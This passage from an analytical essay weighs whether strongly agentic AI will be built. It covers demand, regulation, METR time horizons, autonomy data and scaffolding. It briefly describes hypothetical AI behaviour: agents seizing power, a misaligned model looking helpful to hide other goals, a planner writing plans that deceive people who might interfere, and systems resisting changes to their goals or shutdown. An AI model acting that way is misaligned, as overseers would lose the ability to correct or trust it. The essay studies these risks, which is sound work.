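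However, most of these actions have little to do with takeover. The program that queries the midpoint of an interval chooses its own data, but it has no long-term plan and no use for money or influence. A system could be very good at choosing its data, computation and experiments within limits that people set, and still be a weak pseudo-agent in every other respect. Gwern's argument is more worrying when the useful experiments take place in the outside world and last for months, since a system that runs them well needs patience, resources and ways around obstacles.

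Language models have also weakened the argument somewhat. As Drexler pointed out in 2023, they acquired broad knowledge and skills from existing text, with little or no learning through action. Learning through action may still be how a system surpasses its human examples, as it was for AlphaGo. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. If so, developers might create agents without intending to.

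In the essay, Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them. Gwern also makes the reply in passing, saying that people's preferences differ and some will inevitably choose agents.

### Objectives that get harder

Jenner and Treutlein argue that hard objectives require new and possibly dangerous routes. Their argument also concerns demand, because they expect people to keep giving AI systems harder objectives. This is partly because some things people want, such as preventing all diseases, are difficult in themselves, and partly because rivals make other objectives harder.

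They take an example from Grace, an AI system that tries to make the Democratic party win an election. Such a system could perhaps win by placing advertisements extremely well, without doing anything dangerous. But if the Republicans get a similar system, the Democrats have to beat an opponent that also advertises extremely well. Each side's improvements make winning harder for the other, and there is no obvious level at which both would stop, whereas disease prevention has an end point.

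Grace agrees that competition leaves a lot of room for improvement, because what matters is being better than the opponent. But she expects much of the improvement to cancel out, as when people soon develop resistance to much better advertisements, or incredible virtual prosecutors face incredible virtual defence lawyers. Competition could also stay narrow, since two parties might spend years improving their advertising systems without letting the systems control party money or choose other methods. Jenner and Treutlein's argument is strongest when a side that uses only familiar methods will lose.

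They also answer Grace's point about costly side effects. They agree that people will mostly avoid building systems they know will turn out badly, but see two ways people might not know. The bad outcomes might be too gradual to notice. Or safety methods might work well up to some level of ability and then fail suddenly, so that buyers see few side effects until it is too late. In the invented figures above, the owner would have years of good experience with moderate systems and no warning about the high one.

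How likely anyone is to build strongly agentic systems depends on whether developers can find and fix problems by trial and error until AI is good enough to help solve the rest. Jenner and Treutlein think trial and error will quite likely fail before then, and call this a potential crux. If it keeps working, the buyers Grace describes will learn from small accidents and hold back.

### Motives other than ordinary demand

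Drexler hoped that responsible groups would use advanced services to build up defences before general agents appeared. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, thought the chance to take over the world before those defences were ready would be a compelling motive in itself for many people to build an agent quickly. Drexler's economic argument leaves this motive out.

Shah guessed that Drexler would say an agent could not do this, because it would not be much more capable than the whole collection of services. Wei Dai found that hard to reconcile with Drexler's long section on defending the world against such agents, since ordinary policing and military defence would be enough if the agents were no more capable than services.

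A developer who believes that the first general agent will dominate the world has a reason to hurry, even if the belief is wrong. But the developer must also expect to control the agent, since an agent that seized power for itself would be no use to someone who wanted to rule with it. So this motive is strongest in people who are both ambitious and confident about alignment. These people may take the least care over the agent's goals, which would strengthen the third premise in Ngo's argument, that those goals will be misaligned with ours.

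Readers of Drexler's later work suggested two more motives for building agents, money and defence. Services might meet every need of the productive economy, but a person who simply wants to be richer may prefer an agent that will earn money in any way it can, with little supervision. And if hostile agents are likely to appear anyway, some people will want friendly ones that can respond as quickly, because services under human direction may take longer to decide. Another reader objected that engineers would reject any weapon that modifies itself, since they could not be sure the system they delivered was the one they had tested. On that view, a country would turn to such a weapon only if it were already losing a war.

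### What Drexler changed in 2023

Drexler reviewed his 2019 report in 2023, after GPT-4 came out. He said that the world so far looked like one of AI services. But language models led him to think that general agentic systems might be easier to build than he had expected, and he called their development likely.

His forecast changed less than it seems, because he had already expected people to build AGI unless somebody prevented it. His view of how hard building it would be changed more. In 2019, he thought that general agents required conceptual breakthroughs, while services would grow out of ordinary research. He had also argued that putting every ability into one agent would add complexity for no benefit. Language models do put a broad range of abilities into one system, and he accepted that this undercut his argument significantly, though not decisively. He added that models able to imitate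 all kinds of people could readily attempt the worst kinds of agentic behaviour, whether or not doing so made sense.

In 2023, he still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents were more valuable or safer than services. He listed inertia, a habit of picturing AI as a person, and bragging rights as poor reasons for taking an existential risk. He also noted that people can adapt general models to narrow roles with further training and instructions.

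Even if all of this is true, it does little to answer the reply, because people do act for poor reasons. Drexler's argument is now best understood as advice about what to build, and as some reason to hope that useful services will be available when dangerous agents arrive. It no longer gives much reason to expect those agents to arrive late.

### What the leading developers sell

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes how, at the end of 2024, companies began to market and deploy "AI agents" as the next big advance. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, the laboratories are trying to make AI agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

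Software is the clearest case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models write more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's systems, and that Google advertises its Gemini 4 Neon model as first on an index of coding agents.

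Leading companies now compete over whose agents work best, whereas Grace imagined in 2022 that most demand would be for systems that transform an input in a known way. Her argument about a moderate level of agency has held up better. Programming suits moderate agency because tests quickly show whether code works, another programmer can review it, and a company can usually undo a mistake. Leaving an agent alone with a coding task for a day does not show that a customer wants one that would pursue an objective for years by whatever means it finds.

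AI developers may want strongly agentic systems more than their customers do. A company that could have AI do its research would gain a great deal even if no outside buyer trusted the same system to run a business. Freedom Bunker quotes a Google employee, Logan Kilpatrick, as saying in September 2026 that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their successors. Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, dangerous and ill-advised for any company. He says current AI cannot do it but may be able to soon.

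Drexler would answer that automated research doesn't require a general agent, and perhaps it doesn't. But the companies with the most computing power are also the ones that have a use for agents in research. The reply therefore doesn't have to rely, as its casual version did, on hobbyists, who would never have a frontier model. Researchers would need to measure how agentic the systems in use are.

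### Proposals to hold back

Rules might keep strong agents from appearing even if demand doesn't. Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face make the most direct proposal, that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They argue that the risks to people increase as people give up more control to a system, and they rank systems by how much the model decides.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still control |
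|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

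They allow that autonomy brings benefits as well, since a more autonomous system can help with more things and needs less guidance. Their preference is for semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. (Bengio's non-agentic "Scientist AI" would stop further down the scale.)

Their top level overlaps only partly with strong agency. A program that writes ten lines of code, runs them and stops would fit their description of that level, though they also say that a fully autonomous system goes beyond predefined constraints. A patient, resourceful system that runs a company with a fixed set of tools would be one level lower, and could be far more dangerous. Anyone drafting a ban based on this scale would have to specify in much more detail which constraints count. The ban would also affect coding agents, which companies already sell, because they write and run code.

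Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, would require its models never to resist correction or shutdown (Reuters, *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*). The models could not create their own goals or extend a task beyond what people have authorised (NDTV Profit, *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*). Microsoft also says it would give up some capability, generality or autonomy to keep people in control.

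A model that obeyed this code could still be quite agentic when pursuing an authorised task. But it would not build its own power station to keep a room at 68 degrees, because nobody had authorised one, and it would let people switch it off. The code is therefore closer to a plan for aligned agents than to a refusal to build agents, and it works only if training makes models follow it. Microsoft calls it a "north star" rather than a guarantee, and accepts that written objectives alone cannot ensure alignment. When Microsoft published the draft, it was not yet using the code in training. According to WAM's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), a revised version, due by the end of the year, will guide development in 2027 and beyond.

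Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, proposes laws that would apply to all frontier companies in the United States. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists the main elements:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
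- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

None of these forbids strongly agentic systems. The waiting period comes closest, because it applies to the use where developers have the most reason to want autonomous systems. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself, with an exemption for safety work, and has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei opposes a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

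Critics attack Amodei's plan from both directions. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the plan puts too much trust in the regulator and would let established companies write the rules. TheZvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence, encourages others to do the same, even if it also encourages them to adopt better safety practices.

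### Whom would the limits bind?

The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues is not binding, Microsoft's code would cover only the models Microsoft builds in-house, and Anthropic's delays bind only Anthropic. Amodei accepts that voluntary limits are fragile. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. This is the reply's reasoning applied to promises, since one company can create the risk even though most may keep their commitments.

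A law could bind every American company, but Congress had not passed one. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described American legislation as largely stalled at the end of November, though Democrats were due to take control of both houses in January. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House of Representatives. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster, which Wiblin thinks is probably possible. But President Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects it to be pretty hard to win that many votes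 without weakening the rules. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as protecting models from theft and strengthening export controls.

Because so few developers are at the frontier, a law would not have to cover every hobbyist, as long as hobbyists remain far behind. But it would have to reach beyond the United States. Amodei says that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If American companies delayed each new generation of models by 90 days and Chinese companies did not, the American lead could disappear within two to four generations, assuming that each delay shortened it by the full 90 days.

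Amodei's answer is for the United States to widen its lead over China by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres, and acting against distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. This would give American companies more time to be careful, but it would not stop a Chinese company from building a strong agent once it caught up. That would require the Chinese government to adopt its own limits or agree to them in a treaty.

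## How unevenly is agency spread among today's systems?

The critics' claim is about the typical AI system and the reply is about the most agentic ones, so both need evidence. Which system is typical can depend heavily on whether researchers count models, the products that companies build from them, or the instances running at any moment.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic sells one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards on Fable. In an experiment, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system. Starting from an empty folder, it directed more than 1,000 subagents around the clock for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop. Another customer might use the same model to answer a question in a few seconds. The experiment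 used one model and more than a thousand instances of it, but someone worried about takeover might count one agent, because every subagent was working on the same plan.

Products are also an awkward unit for measuring how agency is spread. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT, which is mainly conversational, with Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. In one week of June 2026, 60% of the exchanges in Codex used an outside tool, but so did 22% of those in ChatGPT. Catalogues such as the AI Agent Index describe agent products one by one, which helps to show what is on sale, but a product with ten users gets one entry, the same as a product with ten million.

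### How long a task can a model finish?

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. METR measures task length by the time a human expert needs, so a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

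METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the model tools, runs it six times on each task, checks the results for cheating, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

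Models are highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. For an 80% chance of success, (t/h)^b must be 1/4, and for a 99% chance it must be 1/99. If b is 1 and a model's 50% horizon is 12 hours, it would succeed 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. An unsupervised agent needs either something like 99% reliability or the ability to notice and repair its own failures.

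The 50% horizon has grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could show the limit of its abilities. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on that set are unreliable.

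METR published its next attempt, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

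The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between people could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether difficulty for an AI rises steadily with human time, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

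A long time horizon is also not the same as strong agency. It measures how difficult a task the model can complete rather than how long the model works, and METR says that agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are too unrealistic to support the conclusions people draw, and quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: software can score every task automatically, none involves other agents, few require the model to economise on a scarce resource, and very few punish mistakes. A system trying to gain power would face opponents, shortages and mistakes it could not undo, so the test leaves out much of what would make an agent dangerous. It does show that the model can keep working towards a fixed goal through many steps, which is part of strong agency. Grace's reflex-driven house-tidier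 could do this only along routes its designers had foreseen.

### Performance on real work

AI companies have begun to publish how their agents perform on the work that employees give them. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the share of these tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing software for running finished models.

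These rates suggest a 50% horizon of roughly two hours on OpenAI's own research work, far below the latest figures on METR's test. The gap is larger at 80% reliability. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. METR's test gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, and extrapolations for later models are longer.

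Part of the gap arises because METR's professionals usually see a task for the first time, so they may take much longer than an expert who already knows the project. A task that METR rates at four hours may therefore take an experienced employee less time. But this does not make the agents any better at the employee's job, and Naam finds that real performance is also improving much more slowly than the extrapolations predict.

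TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents also still struggle to plan experiments and produce reliable results. They often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. A strongly agentic system would catch more of those mistakes and try again, so this is evidence about agency as well as skill. However, the evidence comes from only one company. A model can also fall short of a good researcher's standard and still be a persistent agent at tasks where success is easier to recognise, such as breaking into a computer.

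### How much autonomy do people allow?

Most people use AI models with much less autonomy than the models are capable of. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them in its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic measured each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, about 60 times the median.

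The median barely moved during those months, probably because many new users were joining and controlling Claude closely. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. A product can therefore look less agentic on average even as its most experienced users trust it with more. New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so many of them were still watching.

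Anthropic argues that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Claude's longest turns grew smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users were gradually relying more on abilities the models already had. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans nearly five hours. Anthropic cautions that this figure is not directly comparable with its turn lengths, which measure how long Claude itself worked.

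Anthropic also sampled 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and had Claude rate each from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in 67% of actions on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones. Anthropic sees only its own part of a customer's system, so a person might have checked the work later. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests.

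The highest autonomy scores show why autonomy alone is a poor measure of strong agency. Routine checks that a computer system was working properly scored 8.0. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6, just below trading cryptocurrency for profit at 7.7. A program that sends reminders without supervision is highly autonomous in this sense, but it may be no more of an agent than a thermostat, because it doesn't need to find new ways to achieve a goal.

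Codex provides a comparison across different groups of users. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, measured how many active users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, and how much of the output from Codex and ChatGPT together came from Codex. They counted output in tokens, the small units of text that a model produces. These are the figures for June 2026:

| Group | Share who used Codex | Share of output from Codex |
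|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Users in organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own workers | Nearly all | 99.8% |

Among individuals, more than 99% of users still only had conversations, but the small group using the agent produced about a sixth of all the output. The average Codex user generated at least 19 times as much text in Codex as the average ChatGPT user did in ChatGPT. A critic could correctly say that agents are rare because few people use them, while a proponent could correctly say that they already produce most of the output in organisations. However, output is only a rough guide to agency, since an agent can produce a lot of code while following simple instructions.

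### How fast does the extreme become ordinary?

The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who were not software developers. Johnston and colleagues found that, over the same period, the share of individual Codex users who asked for at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. This counts requests, including any that the agent failed to complete. According to OpenAI, its workers at the 99th percentile of use were regularly running more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June, which requires an average of at least two and a half agents working around the clock.

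Spending on agents by OpenAI's researchers rose for both the typical user and the extreme user. The August figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and the later ones come from OpenAI's November update, as reported by TechRadar. Each figure is the value of one day's agent use at the prices outside customers pay.

| | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | Over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
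| 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |
| Ratio | About 12 | About 7 | About 10 |

OpenAI updated its methods between the two reports, so the August column is only roughly comparable. Even so, the median researcher probably used several times as much in October as in August, but still only about a third of what the 90th percentile had used in August. If the median kept growing at that rate, it would reach the 90th percentile's August level by about the end of the year, but the 90th percentile would probably have risen again by then.

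Given this pattern, critics' observation that a typical user gives an agent little freedom may be out of date within a year, at least in workplaces like OpenAI's. But proponents who point to the most extreme use can't assume that everyone else will soon catch up, because OpenAI's workers have unlimited access, know the tools well and often do work closely related to the models. Johnston and colleagues present these workers as a view of a possible future with few obstacles to adoption, and most organisations will face more.

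### Does a model use the abilities it has?

Neither task length nor autonomy measures motivation. A model might fail a task because it lacks an ability, or because it has the ability and doesn't use it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) try to separate these two causes by defining goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities towards a goal it has been given.

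Suppose a model measures a block correctly 95% of the time when that is its only task, and always picks the tallest block once it knows the heights. If it applied both abilities to three unmeasured blocks, it would find the tallest at least 0.95^3, or about 86%, of the time. If it succeeds only 60% of the time because it measures one block and guesses about the others, the gap of about 26 percentage points reflects a lack of goal-directedness. A weaker model that measures every block carefully could succeed less often and still be more goal-directed.

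Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks that each require several abilities together, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. This supports the critics' view of AI systems as only weakly goal-directed more strongly than a low score on an ordinary benchmark could. But the models date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since had strong reasons to train this weakness out of their models, because a customer who pays for an agent wants it to use every ability it has.

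The test also covers only goals that people assign. A model could pursue every assigned goal with full effort and have no goals once the task was over, or it could hold back on an assigned goal because it had a different one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that a system with misaligned goals may look competent and helpful because helpful behaviour serves those goals. Good behaviour alone therefore becomes weaker evidence of models' goals as they improve.

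### Rare, common or concentrated?

Moderate agency is now common among the leading models. Several companies sell models that can work through many steps, use tools and complete software tasks lasting hours. Strong agency is much rarer, and none of these measures clearly shows a system that has it in full. The nearest case is perhaps the operating system that Fable 5.2 built over eight days of coordinated work. That goes far beyond the house-tidier, but an engineer chose the objective, and nobody was trying to stop the model.

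People still set most of the long-range direction for AI agents. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, but high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what the agents produced. OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

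The most intensive use seems to be concentrated among a few developers and their heaviest customers. This impression comes partly from OpenAI and Anthropic having released far more data than most companies. But these developers also have the strongest models, the cheapest access to them and, as the demand for automated research suggests, the most to gain from autonomy. So the most agentic systems are probably also among the most capable. The casual version of the reply could not assume this.

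The critics' premise about typical systems still describes how most individuals use AI. It is much less accurate for organisations, where agents already produce most of the output in OpenAI's data, and it is false inside OpenAI itself. The premise has also changed in meaning since 2022. Grace's weak pseudo-agents were safe partly because they were built from reflexes and weren't capable of more. A leading model that answers a single question and stops may be capable of hours of independent work. If so, it behaves like a weak pseudo-agent only because of the product and the user's request, which anyone with access to the model can change.

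## Can added software turn a weak model into a strong agent?

A model may be a weak agent because it lacks the abilities that long tasks need, or because it has them but stops after one answer. Scaffolding can get a model to use abilities it already has, but it helps much less when the model lacks them.

### How the loop works

Many engineers call scaffolding a "harness". A simple one works like this:

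1. A user writes a goal, and the program stores it in a file.
2. The program sends the model the goal and any notes so far, and the model proposes a plan or a next step.
3. The program carries out the step, for example by searching the web or sending an email.
4. The program adds the result to the notes.
5. The program checks whether a stopping test is met. If not, it goes back to step 2.

Suppose a village choir needs a hall for 60 people on a Saturday in June, for less than £400. On Monday, the model proposes listing the local halls, writing to them all and booking the cheapest that fits. The program runs a search, saves a list of five halls and calls the model again. The model drafts five emails, and the program sends them. Nothing more happens until Tuesday afternoon, when a reply restarts the loop. The cheapest hall is full all June. On Wednesday, replies show that a second hall holds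 only 50 people and a third costs £450. The model suggests asking the third hall whether it charges less for an afternoon. It does, and on Thursday the hall confirms a booking for £380. The program finds that the date, capacity and price are within the limits, so it stops.

In this example, the program provides the persistence, because it would have kept calling the model for weeks if the test had kept failing, and the file provides the memory. The program also prompts the model to reconsider after every result, but the model thought of asking about an afternoon. A weaker model might have written to the full hall again every day, and the loop would have been just as persistent, rather like Grace's house-tidier pushing against the wardrobe.

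Long tasks also require the system to notice its mistakes. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets a step wrong with probability e, and the loop catches and repairs a fraction c of the errors. If any uncaught error ruins the task, the chance of success is

(1 − e(1 − c))^n.

In a 200-step task with a 2% error rate per step, a loop that catches no errors succeeds about 2% of the time. One that catches half of them succeeds about 13% of the time, and one that catches 90% succeeds about 67% of the time. Automatic tests can catch many of the errors in programming, but in a negotiation the model usually has to detect errors itself, and the software can only prompt it to check.

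People were building such loops by 2023. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini list AutoGPT and BabyAGI among the early examples. They also describe Smallville, a simulated town in which GPT-3.5 controlled the residents. The program recorded in text what each resident saw, then used the model to pick out the important memories and plan the next day. One resident started a day with the goal of running in a local election, and by the evening the whole town was discussing his chances. GPT-3.5 could not have done this by itself, because a language model alone does not form memories or carry out long-term plans.

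In the same year, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed several kinds of improvement, including scaffolding, that people had made to models after the initial training. They estimated that most of these improvements raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Models have changed too much since then for us to judge from this estimate what scaffolding adds today.

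### Joining a planner to an executor

Wei Dai and Rohin Shah argued about this kind of system in 2019, while discussing Drexler's claim that general agents would need conceptual breakthroughs but AI services would not. Dai asked why someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that executes them, and give both access to the internet. If that worked, agents could arrive almost as soon as good services did, leaving little time to prepare for them.

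Shah first answered that the long-term optimisation would have to come from somewhere. He imagined a plan-maker that thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and a plan-executor that carries out the next step. Each does a limited job and stops. Shah thought the pair could be generally intelligent without instrumental goals such as gaining resources.

Dai considered a planner asked for a plan to cure cancer. Limiting its thinking time would not stop it from producing a plan that caused human extinction or deceived people who might interfere. A human reader could reject the plan, but someone in a hurry to build an agent might leave out that reader and optimise the planner to write for machines.

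Shah conceded that he had said the wrong thing, and that the instrumental goals would be in the plan, one level above the services. He felt this made them easier to deal with, though he couldn't really say why. But he pointed out that people could read the plan or check it against a model of what humans approve of, whereas a single opaque agent might have no separate plan to read and might resist changes to its goal. He thought such checks could become normal practice if they were easy enough, because a builder would gain little by removing them.

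Dai was right that people could assemble agents this way. The choir's booking system joins a plan-maker to a plan-executor with an internet connection, and such a system needs very little code. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey of agent design, describes one successful coding scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, as roughly 100 lines of Python.

Shah was right about where the plan would be, but this doesn't make the combined system less of an agent. If a system builds a power station that cuts off the neighbours' electricity, it makes no difference to them whether the idea came from a service or from a plan in a text file. The only benefit of a separate plan is that it gives people a chance to intervene, and not every scaffold produces one. Many simple loops choose one action at a time, so a reviewer sees a single email or command and has to guess where it leads.

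Shah also expected well-integrated systems to gradually replace structured collections of services as computing power, data and models grew. He thought structured systems would still do the hardest tasks at any time, until integrated ones caught up on those tasks. If so, elaborate scaffolding should matter less for a given task as models improve.

### What scaffolding adds to current models

Some of the largest recent gains come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at first. The standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.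 OpenAI changed the software to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it. The score nearly tripled, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later tested newer models both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the GPT-6 scores, and TheZvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6.2.

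| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November 2026) | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100.0% |

The first row is only roughly comparable with the others, because OpenAI ran those tests itself on the public games.

These gains don't show that software can turn weak agents into strong ones. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and continue from summaries, as they do in ChatGPT and Codex, so the standard setup removes something the models normally have. GPT-6 Astra's results at six levels of reasoning effort suggest how much this matters. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup but only from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one, so thinking harder before each move made little difference once the model could keep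 its conclusions.

Coding agents show smaller and less consistent effects. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, three scaffolds that programmers already use. They also reran each model with nothing changed, because the same system can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. No scaffold was consistently best. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome on about 13% of the hardest tasks, and rerunning the same system changed about as many.

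Some pairings of scaffold and model did show real effects. With one model, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 percentage points, apparently because it did not continue answers that reached a length limit. With another model, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

The differences between models were much larger than the differences between scaffolds. Of the 45 hardest tasks, the weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved at most 15 in any scaffold, while the strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, solved at least 36 in every scaffold.

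METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It found no statistically significant difference in time horizon between the specialised products that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models and the two general scaffolds METR usually uses. One of these scaffolds, ReAct, is a plain loop of acting and seeing the result. In the other, Triframe, some copies of the model advise, others propose actions and others rate the proposals before the program carries out the best one. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of resampled results for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% for GPT-5.

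Other comparisons have found much bigger gaps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on general research tasks and found that the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by up to 28 points. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and the gap was 14 points with those runs included. In one of the better scaffolds, the model wrote a plan without using tools, and a fresh call of the same model carried it out. This is close to the pairing that Dai and Shah discussed. But the plain loop had different tools from the other scaffolds, so planning may not explain the whole gap. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the planning step may have replaced thinking that the model would normally do by itself.

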